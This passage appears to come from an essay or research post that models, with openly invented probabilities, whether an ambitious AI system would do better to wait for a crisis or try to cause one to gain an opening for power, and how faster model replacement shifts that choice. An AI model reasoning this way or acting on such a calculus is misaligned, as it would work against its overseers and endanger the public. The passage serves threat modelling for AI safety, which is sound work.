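The calculation also suggests that replacing models quickly would give a very ambitious system more reason to act early. If developers replaced a system after one year on average instead of three, its chance of seeing a crisis before it was replaced would drop from 6 to 2 percent. That would be safer if the system could only wait for a crisis. But trying to cause one would then be a better option for the system than waiting if the attempt had more than about a 1.4 percent chance of creating an opening. The system would also have less time to prepare, which might matter more.

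All these numbers are invented except the 70 percent, which comes from governments, not AI systems. The result depends most on the chance of creating an opening. If that chance were 3 percent instead of 10, even the system in the top row would do better to wait. A system would have to estimate this chance without any past cases involving AI systems. The record of human plotters, including Parvus, who was confident enough to name the month, suggests that it could easily be too optimistic.
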